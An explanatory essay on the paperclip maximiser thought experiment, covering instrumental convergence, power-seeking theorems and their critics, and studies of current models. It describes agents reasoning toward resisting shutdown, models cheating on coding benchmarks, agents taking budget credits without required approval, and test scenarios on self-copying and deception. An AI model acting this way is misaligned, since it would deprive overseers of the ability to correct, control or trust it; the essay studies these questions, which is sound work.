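# The paperclip maximiser, and whether companies would stop AI research on seeing a catastrophic risk

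## What is the paperclip maximiser, and what was it meant to show?

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about a highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI destroys humanity along the way because people, and everything they live on, contain material it can use. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom put the example into print in 2003, and it has since become the standard illustration of the fear that a machine could be extremely good at reaching a goal no human would want it to reach. It also raises the question of whether the companies that build advanced AI would stop if they saw such a danger coming.

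LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the reference site of an online community that discusses reasoning and AI risk, describes a machine of roughly human intelligence that starts by collecting paperclips, earning money to buy them, or manufacturing them. It then works on increasing its own intelligence, since a more intelligent machine will make more paperclips. The improvements build on one another until the machine is far more intelligent than humans, and it turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. It never changes its goal, because a version of itself with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. Even without runaway self-improvement, a less capable machine might take over through some fairly narrow trick in a society that already ran largely on AI.

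Philosophers distinguish final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve another goal. The machine's final goal is to make paperclips. Its instrumental goals include acquiring money, factories and greater intelligence, and all the damage in the story comes from its pursuit of them.

### Where the example came from

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), a short conference paper, defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the ablest humans at almost everything, including scientific invention, practical wisdom and social skills. The paper mentions paperclips twice, first in a list of ways superintelligence differs from other technologies, under the point that artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives. Bostrom wrote that a machine might serve humanity with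 no wish to rebel, and that it also seemed "perfectly possible" to have one whose only goal was "something completely arbitrary", such as making paperclips, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. Bostrom was arguing against the habit of picturing a machine as a kind of person, whether a resentful slave or a wise elder.

The other mention comes in a discussion of how a project could go wrong. The builders might make a superintelligence that serves only them. Or a well-meaning team might make "a big mistake in designing its goal system" and end up with a machine that converts the Earth into paperclip factories. Bostrom then added a subtler failure, a "false utopia" that people today might judge desirable but that had permanently lost things essential to human flourishing.

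Between these two passages, Bostrom argued that a rational agent would keep its top goal. Suppose that goal is X, and the agent can see that turning itself into an agent that wants Y would make X less likely. It would judge the change by X, and so would not make it. Bostrom found this reassuring, since a superintelligence that started out friendly would stay friendly. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maximiser would keep wanting to make paperclips. Bostrom limited the argument to machines with a definite, clearly identified top goal, and granted that humans often have no such goal.

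In March 2003, before Bostrom presented the paper that summer, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians mailing list of a "computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Yudkowsky, who had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI) in 2000, did not explain there how a machine might come to have such a goal. Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky on other matters but credits nobody for the paperclips. Conference papers take months to prepare, so we can't tell from the dates who thought of the idea first. In a podcast interview published as MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), Yudkowsky claimed the idea and then allowed that "It could still be Bostrom."

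Keith Henson, a contributor to one of the mailing lists, objected that a machine which thought about what paperclips are for might switch to plastic or to report covers, and eventually abandon paper for magnetic media. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, replied: "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Unlike Henson's machine, a paperclip maximiser has no further purpose, such as keeping documents together, that would give it a reason to replace paperclips.

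Bostrom gave the fuller version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the scenario to a wide audience. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI and human extinction, use it to illustrate "perverse instantiation", in which a system achieves what its makers asked for in a way they would hate. A natural fix is to ask for less, such as having the machine make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down.

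Bostrom answers that even this machine might never stop. Suppose it scores 1 if a million paperclips exist and 0 if they do not. After making them, it is almost certain that it has succeeded, but sensors can fail and memories can be false, so its expected score is slightly below 1. Counting again might reveal a shortage that it could fix, which raises the expected score slightly. Because the goal includes no penalty for the resources used, checking again always has a higher expected score than stopping, and the machine has a reason to turn the planet into equipment for checking. *Superintelligence* calls this "infrastructure profusion", and *Superintelligence 12*, a summary written for an online reading group, gives the same argument for a target of only ten paperclips.

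The argument applies only to a machine that maximises expected score and attends to nothing else. Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously behave like that. They add that it is unclear whether a generally intelligent AI would have to. A designer could also try to build in a penalty for effort, or a threshold at which a result is good enough. The million-paperclip case is best taken as a warning that "stop when finished" is much harder to specify than it sounds.

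### A badly worded order, or a goal nobody chose

Most retellings begin with an instruction. In The Decoder's *AGI could end humanity in more subtle ways*, for instance, someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it takes the instruction literally. On this reading, the AI does what its makers asked, but they made the wrong request.

Yudkowsky has complained that this gets the story wrong. In the 2018 interview he called it a distortion to imagine a paperclip factory whose AI takes over the universe. He said the first AI with general abilities would come from a research laboratory that was trying to build one, and its staff would not be foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips. He worried that it is technically difficult to give an AI any particular goal and have it keep that goal, so the machine ends up pursuing something effectively random. He had in mind a goal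 that happened to be best fulfilled by a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. To mark the difference, LessWrong's current reference entry is titled *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*. It describes the intended lesson as a failure of "inner alignment", in which people give the AI some other goal but its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary from outside. A badly worded order would instead be a failure of "outer alignment".

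A machine could acquire a goal that nobody chose through the training used to make a frontier model, meaning an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Developers first train a large neural network to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and an automatic process adjusts the network to make highly rated behaviour more likely. Developers choose the texts and the scores, but they do not write a goal directly into the network, and it could score well in training while pursuing something other than what the scores were meant to encourage.

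The written record only partly supports Yudkowsky's account of what he originally meant. In May 2003, two months after the Extropians post, Yudkowsky (2003) sent *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* to two mailing lists. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the problem was people doing it by accident. He said the scary part was "someone getting the definitions *wrong*", so that the AI did not do what they thought it would. That is closer to the badly worded order than to the molecular squiggle. Bostrom's phrase about a mistake in designing a goal system is broad enough to cover both.

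Both readings describe misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended, but they differ in what the makers could notice. A careful colleague might catch a bad instruction by reading it. A goal that formed during training isn't written down anywhere, and the system may behave well for as long as doing so also serves that unchosen goal. The makers could therefore take every precaution when writing instructions and still have no clear moment when they saw the danger.

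### What the story claims

Nobody in this debate predicts a universe of paperclips, and the scenario does not require a factory. According to LessWrong's entry, the example uses paperclips because no one is likely to build such a machine and because they carry little emotional charge, unlike goals such as curing cancer or winning wars. Yudkowsky uses the word for anything that would be worthless "even from a very cosmopolitan perspective", meaning even to someone prepared to find value in forms of life very unlike our own.

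The paperclip maximiser does not need malice to be dangerous. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, reports Bostrom's view that the danger comes "not necessarily from evil motives" but from a powerful, wholly nonhuman agent without common sense. The machine has nothing against people, but they are made of matter it could use. It does not need to be conscious either. Bostrom wrote of the inner life of an artificial intellect "if it has one", and Yudkowsky told Harris that two factual questions are enough to make a paperclip maximiser: how many paperclips would follow from a given policy, and which policy would lead to a very large number of them. A system could keep answering those questions and acting on the answers without feeling anything.

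The remaining claim is about possibility. Great ability does not guarantee goals that people would endorse (the orthogonality thesis is the general form of this), and a harmless-sounding goal can call for dangerous means, which is called instrumental convergence. Bostrom's phrase "perfectly possible" does not indicate how likely such a machine is. Estimating that would require evidence about how real systems acquire their goals, which a thought experiment cannot provide.

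### If the builders saw it coming

Despite how the scenario ends, Bostrom concluded in the 2003 paper that overall risk seemed lowest if superintelligence arrived "with great care, as soon as possible". He argued that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to take the risk at some point. Once built, it could help remove other threats to human survival, such as war or terrorism with advanced nanotechnology. People may therefore escape the nanotechnology risk altogether if superintelligence comes first, whereas they face both risks in turn if nanotechnology comes first.

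To put the reasoning in numbers, let N be the risk from nanotechnology and S the risk from superintelligence. Building superintelligence first carries a total risk of S, if it then removes the other threat. Waiting carries a total risk of N + (1 − N)S, which is larger whenever N is above zero and S is below one. This assumes that S stays fixed, but the usual reason for waiting is to lower it. With invented figures of 5 per cent for N and 20 per cent for S, waiting raises the total risk from 20 to 24 per cent. If the extra years allowed researchers to halve S, waiting would lower the total to 14.5 per cent. When waiting would lower S, "with great care" and "as soon as possible" conflict, and the paper does not say which should take priority.

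Yudkowsky had made a similar case for haste earlier, in a 1999 mailing-list post, *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. He argued that delay greatly increased the chance of a devastating war and that people would do best to create a powerful AI "as fast as possible". By 2023 he was calling for a moratorium on further training runs. Bostrom's emphasis also shifted, though less. In a 2015 interview with The Register, he warned that "Technology will not wait for us" but wanted hard work on the problem of control to come before superintelligence.

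That warning, like the "sooner or later" of 2003, assumes that some of the people who could build a dangerous machine will do so. Bill Hibbard, the critic whom Yudkowsky was answering in May 2003, expected this because he thought wealthy organisations would own the most powerful AIs and give them the organisations' own values, which for a corporation meant profit. Hibbard wanted a public movement to force regulation on these organisations. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could successfully impose safe design on a builder who opposed it.

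Whether builders would stop depends partly on which of four degrees of stopping is meant. Withholding means not releasing a model. A company might find that its newest model is expert at breaking into computer networks, and keep it from customers while its own staff continue to use it. Pausing means suspending some work for a time. A laboratory might interrupt a training run for two months to find out why the model has been deceiving its testers, and then resume. Pacing means slowing overall progress. The leading developers might agree to leave at least a year between one generation of models and the next. Halting means ending a line of research, such as a company's programme on self-improving AI, until somebody shows it to be safe.

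These measures offer very unequal protection against a paperclip maximiser. If Yudkowsky is right that the first one would appear in a research laboratory, withholding it from customers leaves it running where it is most dangerous. A pause helps only if the builders find the fault before they resume, and pacing gives them time that they may not use well. A halt removes the danger from the company that halts, but on Bostrom's premise another builder would then create the dangerous system instead.

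## Why would a harmless goal end in catastrophe?

Builders have a reason to stop only if a harmless-sounding goal really can lead to disaster. The argument that it can has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Orthogonality: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, including a goal that gives no weight to people.
2. Maximisation without an upper limit: the agent always prefers more of what it wants, and no amount is enough.
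3. Instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals have reason to seek many of the same means, such as resources and staying switched on.
4. Capability: the agent can get those means even when people try to prevent it.
5. Therefore the agent takes what people need in order to live, and they cannot stop it.

Orthogonality allows for a highly intelligent machine with no concern for people, but such a machine might make a single paperclip and then stop. The damage is so large because the goal has no upper limit, and there is always more metal to turn into paperclips. Instrumental convergence brings the machine into conflict with people in particular, because they can switch it off and are using land, energy and metal that it could use for paperclips. Whether the machine wins that conflict depends on how capable it is, and one with the intelligence of a mouse would only be a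 nuisance.

Together these premises support a conclusion about what such an agent would do, but not about whether anyone will build one. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a fuller version of the argument, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, that tries to address this question. Carlsmith adds that powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable by 2070, that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that well-aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.

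Most of the philosophical dispute concerns instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would share certain basic "drives". In Bostrom's standard definition, from 2012, a means is convergent if having it would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". The usual candidates are survival, resources, greater intelligence and keeping one's present goals. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) compares this with chess, where a novice cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict that the grandmaster will gain pieces or position and then win.

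### What staying switched on is worth

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 paperclips a day in a factory that will run for 1,000 days. If nobody switches it off, it will make a million. At the start there is a 10 per cent chance that its operators will switch it off for good, which lowers its expected output to 900,000. Removing that risk would raise expected output by 100,000 paperclips, so the agent would gain by removing it if doing so took less than 100 days' output.

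The calculation changes if the agent might fail to disable the switch. Suppose it succeeds with probability p, and operators who catch it trying will certainly shut it down. Trying then yields p × 1,000,000 expected paperclips, against 900,000 for leaving the switch alone, so the agent does better by trying only when p is above 0.9. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of success does better by leaving the switch alone, and from outside it looks just like an agent that is indifferent to shutdown. If it later became more capable, it could start to resist shutdown without any change in its goal.

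Its designers might add a penalty that counts any interference with the switch as a loss of 200,000 paperclips. That outweighs the gain of 100,000, so the agent leaves the switch alone. But if the factory can run for 10,000 days, the same 10 per cent risk means an expected loss of a million paperclips, and the penalty no longer deters the agent. Any fixed penalty will fail like this once the possible output is large enough. Thorstad calls the general case "rapid swamping", in which an agent could achieve enough of its goal to outweigh, by its own values, the harm of disempowering humanity.

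A capped goal removes the reason to acquire ever more metal, but not the reason to prevent an early shutdown. Suppose the agent is told to make 500 paperclips, which takes half a day, and scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected score is 0.9 with the 10 per cent risk of shutdown and 1 without it. Preventing shutdown therefore gains the agent a tenth of its maximum score, the same proportion as before. The cap does help once the work is done. If shut down on the second morning, the capped agent would lose almost nothing (leaving aside Bostrom's worry about endless recounting), whereas the uncapped one would lose 999,000 paperclips.

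Apart from the penalty, neither agent counts anything except paperclips. Thorstad thinks the general argument overlooks the other values an agent might have. Money would help most people with most of their goals, yet most would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also value fairness and the welfare of others. Similarly, power might be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it. Many agents might also pursue some power, as people do when they ask for a salary, without seeking to permanently disempower humanity. The catastrophe requires agents to seek power to that extreme, so showing that power is useful is far from enough to show that they would cause one.

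### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) expressed the intuition mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, set by a reward function. A policy is a rule for choosing the next move, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

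Their main example is a small graph with three moves from the starting point. One leads to shutdown, a state the agent can never leave. Going left leads to a pair of states, and the agent can stay permanently in only one of them. Going right leads to another pair, and there it can stay in either. If we ignore moving back and forth for ever, the agent can settle in four places: shutdown, one on the left and two on the right. If each place has a random reward, with no place favoured, each will be the best about a quarter of the time. An agent that cares only about where it ends up will therefore go right half the time and choose shutdown a quarter of the time, although none of its rewards is for survival.

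The theorem relies on counting and does not assume any particular probabilities. If the rewards in any reward function are reshuffled among the states in every possible way, going right is optimal in at least as many cases as going left. An agent that values shutdown at 3, each of the two left-hand states at 2 and each of the two right-hand states at 1 will choose shutdown. If the 3 is swapped with one of the right-hand 1s, the agent goes right instead. Turner and colleagues also proved that agents maximising their long-run average reward tend not to end up in any one particular resting state, and shutdown is usually modelled as such a state. In the video game Pac-Man, death leads to a single "game over" screen while survival leaves thousands of possible endings, so most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unlike the game's own scoring.

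"Power" has a precise meaning here. The power of a state s is

(1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where V*(s) is the total reward that the best policy would earn from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. E stands for the average over the reward functions that the agent might have. Power is thus the ability to do well at whatever one turns out to want. It does not always decide the best move. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* includes a case in which one route keeps three destinations open and a more direct route leads to only two of them. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the roomier route has more power, at 3/4 against 2/3, yet the direct route is optimal two times out of three.

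The theorem covers optimal policies, which trained systems rarely have. It also counts every reshuffling of the rewards equally, although designers do not choose rewards at random. Trained networks may also pursue something other than their reward, so even a complete list of reward functions would not be a list of the goals that training produces. The paper only conjectures that agents will gather resources at the expense of others, and it cautions that its results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power.

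Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relaxed the assumption of optimality, which brings the mathematics closer to trained systems. They found a similar tendency in many decision procedures, provided that the procedure is "retargetable", meaning that someone can set it to serve different goals. The result is still based on counting possible goals, though, and does not show which of them a given training process will produce.

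Thorstad challenges the counting with a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could solve the shutdown problem by adding Dreamland. A defender can reply that a sophisticated agent would recognise Dreamland as shutdown under another name, but then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

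This seems to me a good objection to using the theorem to predict what agents will do when we don't know their goals. It doesn't affect the factory example. Dreamland has no paperclips, so a paperclip maximiser would stay out however many states Dreamland had.

### Wouldn't a clever machine see what we meant?

Marks accepts many people's first objection, that a machine intelligent enough to take over the world would realise that nobody wanted the world turned into paperclips. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser could describe human wishes well and see exactly where its own preferences differ from them, but it would have no reason to act on that knowledge unless doing so helped it make paperclips.

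The reply defeats the simple form of the objection, because a machine can understand a wish without sharing it. Thorstad has a better version, based on how developers now give instructions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives every living person tumours so that it can test drugs on them. It is easy to imagine such a disaster if programmers must write the goal as a bare formula. But a language model receives requests in ordinary words, and it has learned from a vast amount of human writing how people interpret them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would consider giving everyone tumours if it were a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused, and said that the aim was to save lives and not to cause needless harm.

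A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power and something to gain, so researchers now test models in more demanding settings. More broadly, Thorstad argues that known failures are small. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. That agent was very simple, and Thorstad argues that broader training should narrow the range of such mistakes. Yudkowsky's version of the story withstands this objection better than the version with a badly worded order, because the fault in his version is in the system's goal and not in how it interprets an instruction.

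The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a machine could outdo humans at everything and escape their control assumes general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. The claim that intelligence can be combined with any goal assumes instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. Müller and Cannon doubt that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could prevail over humans. They argue that a machine with general intelligence could think about its goal and might give it up. They conclude that the argument fails if "intelligence" has the same meaning throughout.

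A defender can use the instrumental sense in both places. To win, a machine needs to be good at science, planning, persuasion and fighting, which are all instrumental skills. It could even discuss the value of paperclips with insight, as a historian can explain a religion without believing in it. If it then considered which goal to have, it might choose the one that would lead to the most paperclips.

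I think this reply shows that such a machine is possible, which is all that orthogonality requires. It does not show that a machine would easily develop one of the two abilities without the other in practice. People learn to plan and to question their plans together, and a system that learns from human writing may do the same. But questioning a goal doesn't necessarily lead to kindness, since people who reflect for a lifetime still disagree about what matters.

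### Does every agent want power?

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the paper later published as *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about an agent from its rationality alone. Gallow imagines picking the agent's desires at random, then looks for choices it would make more often than chance would suggest. Gallow finds that such agents favour choices that leave less to luck, protect their present desires, and leave them more choices later. They have no general tendency to gather resources or become more intelligent, and Gallow concludes that the support for Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe is weak at best.

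An early reader complained that the decision problems in the draft included nothing like the actions on Bostrom's list. Gallow answered that the aim was to prove things about every decision problem, not one in particular. But energy and money are useful for nearly everything in our world, and a result that must also hold in worlds where they are useless will not reflect this. According to Thorstad, Gallow does address the actual world, arguing that disempowering humanity might close off options because it would leave the agent with fewer others to deal with.

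In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of when an action "promotes" a goal, and that neither of the two main kinds of account supports the alarming conclusion. In one kind, an action promotes a goal by making it more likely to be achieved. In the other, promotion depends on how well the action fits the goal.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) states the premise more exactly and partly defends it. Tarsney assumes that an agent assigns a numerical value to each possible outcome and chooses the option with the highest expected value. The agent's power is the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes, each with a probability. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose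 the first. If the first position widens the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

Survival usually counts as more power in this sense. A surviving agent can always do nothing, which gives it roughly the same lottery as being destroyed, and it has other choices as well. Money, energy and computing power also count if they help an agent whatever its goal is.

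But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then the ranking often gives no answer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One button lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome to a 25 per cent chance, leaving the rest at about 8 per cent each. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster presses the first button, because ruling out the disaster guarantees an outcome it likes. An agent that cares about only one prize presses the second, which gives it a 25 per cent chance of the prize instead of 11. Neither button gives more power in a sense that would let us predict which one an unknown agent would press. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could support such predictions for every pair.

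The uncertainty shrinks as the amount of power an agent could gain grows. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, is at least as good as anything else for every agent of this kind, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be quite useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI that has a real chance of such power, unless the AI's prospects are already very good or it would have to give up a great deal to make the attempt. Instrumental convergence is much less predictive in a world of many rival agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life.

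One agent's power does not always reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily go along with anyone else's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way, as a paperclip maximiser and humans would over every ton of metal. We also know the maximiser's goal, so the cases where Tarsney's ranking gives no answer matter less for it than for an AI that nobody understands.

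This makes the capability premise more important than it first appears, because a machine strong enough to prevail is also one for which seeking power is most likely to be worthwhile. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals or be hard to align, and adds that a 50 per cent chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be enough to worry about.

### Would it keep wanting paperclips?

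*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) raises a separate objection to Bostrom's argument that a rational agent will protect its present goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent can drop a goal without ever breaking this rule, because it has not yet failed to achieve the goal while it still has it, and after dropping it, the failure no longer concerns any goal of its own.

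One critic gives the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the wish overnight and leave the wall unfinished. She doesn't press it. On the view the critic disputes, she has done nothing irrational, because she paints while she wants a blue wall and stops only once she no longer wants one. The critic replies that her mistake is deciding not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that point and needs to keep the wish in order to finish it.

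I find the critic more persuasive, at least for an agent that cares about the wall. In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan agreed that keeping a goal normally makes success more likely and is usually instrumentally rational. His claim was narrower: giving up the goal is not irrational. Other people in the discussion traced the disagreement to two kinds of agent, which they wrote as formulas:

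- E[Σ V₀(sₜ)]: the agent adds up the value of all future states sₜ as judged by V₀, the goal it has now.
- E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)]: the agent judges each future state by Vₜ, whatever goal it will have at that time.

A V₀ agent has Bostrom's reason to protect its goal, but a Vₜ agent does not and would choose goals that were very easy to satisfy if it could rewrite its own. Southan did not accept that his argument depended on this distinction, and said the argument was not a prediction about how any agent would behave.

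The paperclip maximiser is of the V₀ kind by definition, because it wants there to be paperclips, not merely to get whatever it happens to want. (In the economist Joshua Gans's model, a similar concern makes such a machine wary of building a stronger successor.) Southan and colleagues show that rationality alone does not guarantee this stubbornness. It depends on the form of the goal, and we would need a reason to expect training to produce goals of that form. Southan allowed that there could be good reasons, such as the resemblance between AI systems and the humans they learn from.

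### One goal or many

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raised the remaining objection in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that the theory tacitly assumes that a model will concentrate on "a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it by cleanly calculating consequences. Anthropic's researchers had found models to be far more psychologically complex. Models pick up a great variety of humanlike motives and characters from the human writing on which they first train.

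Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence that wanted a hundred things would be just as dangerous, and that theorists talk about one goal because it is easier to explain. If a superintelligence values a staple more than a paperclip, and each takes a gram of steel, it will turn all the steel into staples. If its interest in each product fades as the supply grows, it will make some of both, but it will still leave no steel for people.

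This shows that having many goals does not in itself protect people, but Amodei's point was also about what the goals are. A machine that wanted only paperclips, staples and ninety-eight similar things would leave no resources for humans. A set of motives learned from human writing would probably include some concern for people. If that concern, like the other motives, weakened as it was satisfied, the machine would act on it early, because the first resources spent on any goal achieve the most. How people fared would then depend on how strong the concern was, and on whether the machine cared about their actual welfare or only something that resembled it.

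Yudkowsky's arithmetic also assumes a coherent agent, one that adds up everything it values and picks the largest total. A system with conflicting motives may not do this. Other critics of the essay replied that such conflicts are ways of coping with limited ability, and that a sufficiently advanced system would outgrow them and act as if it were maximising. They added that an agent guided by virtues or rules could also decide that it ought to become more powerful. The claim that ability tends to produce maximisers is a prediction about how minds develop. Tarsney assumes maximisation for the sake of the mathematics but is sceptical of the usual argument for it, that other kinds of agent expose themselves to guaranteed loss and that training will therefore eliminate them.

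Amodei thought complicated models could still be dangerous. He thought a model might copy the rebellious machines in the science fiction it was trained on, reason its way to the view that humanity should be exterminated, or develop a power-hungry personality. A model could do any of these things without having a fixed goal or trying to make as much as possible of one product.

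## Do today's AI systems behave like the paperclip maximiser?

Today's AI systems already do some of what the paperclip maximiser does, though mostly in tests and only for the length of a task. The paperclip maximiser does three things that researchers can test for separately. It pursues one measure at the expense of everything else, acquires resources that nobody told it to acquire, and resists anyone who tries to switch it off or change its goal. A system can do one of these without the others, so a model that cheats on an exam may not resist being shut down.

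### Pursuing the score

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, looked for runaway maximising in tasks that called for the right amount of something rather than as much as possible. In one task, a language model had to keep two quantities close to fixed targets, much as a body regulates its temperature, while random events pushed them up or down. In another, it divided ten units at each step between two goods, and each extra unit of a good was worth less the more of that good the model already had. The model saw its reward after every step. The researchers ran two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times on each task, for 100 steps each time.

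Both models could usually manage a single target. With two, they often began well and then pushed one quantity far past its target while neglecting the other. In one run, GPT-4o mini added 15 to a quantity, then 20, then 25. By step 99 it was adding 325, though the quantity was already more than 10,000 above its target. In a run of the dividing task, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the same good from step 11 on. Giving the models a hint about balance helped considerably.

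The model was not maximising its reward, which fell as the quantity moved away from the target, although its behaviour looks like a paperclip factory out of control. The paperclip maximiser is dangerous because it is good at achieving its goal, whereas these models were failing at a simple task. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying patterns in their own recent answers, and the sequence 15, 20, 25 fits that explanation. They gave no overall failure rates, and both models are far weaker than current ones.

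Reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure, is closer to the paperclip story because it takes skill. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 recorded runs in which a model had passed a test task. An AI judge read each record, and a second one challenged its verdict. The researchers counted a pass as cheating only if the record showed a specific trick, a knowing decision to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand. They agreed with each other on 31, and the AI judges reached the same verdict on all 31.

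On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, cheating rose steeply between model generations and then fell:

| Developer | Model | Passed tasks in the comparison | Share with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

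The models did not all run under the same conditions. The figures also leave out failed tasks, so when a model stops cheating on a task it cannot solve without cheating, that task drops out of its count. Leaving out failed tasks explains only a little of the improvement at Anthropic. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had cheated on 24 and Fable 5.1 on four.

How often a model cheats depends heavily on opportunity. In much of the cheating, the model found the official solution in a project's stored history, which the test's designers had left within reach. On another set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was only 13 per cent, while Fable 5.1's was 3 per cent, slightly above Fable 5's. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) compared eight models on twenty coding tasks and found that more of them tended to cheat on harder tasks. It also concluded, from runs of Claude Opus 4.8,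 that recent Claude models no longer had the problem users had reported earlier. But Luo and colleagues cite an audit of 731 Opus 4.8 runs by Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, which found that the model had looked up existing solutions in 57 per cent of them. A model's cheating rate can therefore differ greatly from one test to another.

These models sacrifice the real task for a higher score, as the story predicts. Unlike the paperclip maximiser, though, they pursue a score with a maximum, so a model that has passed cannot gain more points.

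### Taking means that nobody offered

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 paper by Yufei He and colleagues, examines whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely than others to pursue instrumental goals. There is reason to suspect they are, since this kind of training rewards results directly. The paper's test, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios covering behaviours such as evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying and deception. A model writes what it would do, and an AI judge decides whether the answer shows the behaviour being tested.

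Finished models differ in many ways besides their use of reinforcement learning, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) instead tested successive saved versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on the same 76 scenarios. The rate was 25 per cent after training on example answers and 38 per cent after training on pairs of better and worse answers. During the next stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, the rate peaked early at 46 per cent, then fell to 12 per cent by the end. In a larger model from the same family, it fell from 36 per cent before the last two stages to 22 per cent after them.

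So reinforcement learning does not always increase such behaviour. Alparslan and colleagues point out that training a model by checking its answers to mathematics problems gives it little reason to seek resources or protect itself. But the test measures only what models write, and some prompts come close to requesting the behaviour. One tells an AI organising a climate conference to describe how it would handle influential sceptics, including any steps people might not immediately notice. The height of the peak is also uncertain, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69 per cent of answers on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak.

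*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) recorded the actions of AI agents in settings designed to resemble ordinary office work. In one of the seven tasks, an agent had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget. It could scale the service down and ask for more money, or it could take credits from another team without the approval the rules required. The researchers ran ten models through eight versions of each task, three times each, and found rule-breaking or similar shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

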